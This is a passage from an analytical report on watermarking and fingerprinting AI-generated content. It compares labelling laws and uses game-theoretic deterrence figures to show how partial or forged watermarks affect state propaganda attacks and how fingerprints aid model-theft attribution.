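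| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, moved from 1 January | Images, audio and video | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and an identifier |

The rules differ in how much they help attribution. The EU requires only a mark showing that a machine produced the content, which could help a reader but not an investigator trying to identify whose machine it was. California requires more detail, but its rule excludes text and covers only providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. China requires a hidden label with the provider's name in the file's metadata, but only encourages watermarks in the content itself.

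Skilled users can remove or forge marks. China's measures forbid doing either maliciously, but to enforce the ban, authorities must first identify who did it.

### Partial marks and forged marks

A state might run covert propaganda abroad using its own company's model. The alarm would be a wave of similar posts, which ordinary enthusiasts could also produce. If the company's watermark survives in only some campaigns, unmarked posts look less like the state's work, and the watermark can backfire in the same way as the North Korean snippet. With the numbers from the smallest game, the watermark raises the probability of attack unless it survives in more than a third of campaigns.

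If the state instead deliberately strips the mark from every campaign, unmarked posts are as suspicious as posts were before the company introduced the mark, and the attack probability stays at 25%. This holds only if the target government knows that the state removes the marks. A government that took a missing mark as proof of innocence would never punish, and the state would attack at every opportunity.

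Forgery is a form of misidentification, because the mark points to the wrong actor. Suppose the mark survives in 40% of campaigns, enough to deter the state completely if nobody can forge it. Now suppose someone else sometimes puts the mark on posts when the state has done nothing. If the state never attacked, every marked post would be a forgery and the government would learn to ignore the mark, so some attacks return. The figures in the next table follow from the smallest game's numbers and are not in Baliga and colleagues' article.

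| How often a forged mark appears when the state did nothing | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 2% of occasions | 5% |
| 4% | 9% |
| 6% | 13% |
| 8% | 42% |

Without a watermark, the attack probability would be 25%, so a little forgery leaves the government better off than having no watermark, but slightly more leaves it much worse off. Punishing marked posts deters the state only if the mark appears much more often after its attacks than at other times. Because the state's gain from attacking is a third of the penalty, the difference must exceed about 33 percentage points. At 8% forgery it is only 32 points, so the government also has to punish some unmarked alarms, which it is willing to do only if attacks are common enough to make those alarms suspicious.

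A watermark deters best when it survives in most output and is hard to forge. A watermark without both properties can still be useful to others, such as a teacher checking an essay, but a government should be careful about punishing anyone based on it.

Fingerprints are best used to check which model a known suspect is running. If someone steals a company's weights and a rival then offers a suspiciously similar service, only the model is in doubt, so the tester makes one comparison instead of 200. If the chance that the rival was using the stolen weights was 50% beforehand, a match on a test with a 1% false-match rate raises it to about 99%.

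Using a fingerprint to search for an unknown culprit is riskier. In the Iranian example, detecting more attacks strengthened deterrence only if the signs pointed to the right actor in at least 70% of the newly detected attacks. When half the tested models are missing from the library, only the strictest of Hu and colleagues' filters would meet that threshold. The two settings differ too much for the 70% figure to be more than a warning.

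A fingerprint test can also clear the innocent, which reduces attacks in the deterrence models. Suppose a developer is thought 50% likely to be responsible and agrees to a test with the lenient filter, which recognises a model from its library 86% of the time. If the test does not point to the developer's model, that probability falls to about 12%. But the result covers only the models that the developer submits. A forbidden model would not be among them unless someone already knew it existed, for instance from records of the chips that trained it.
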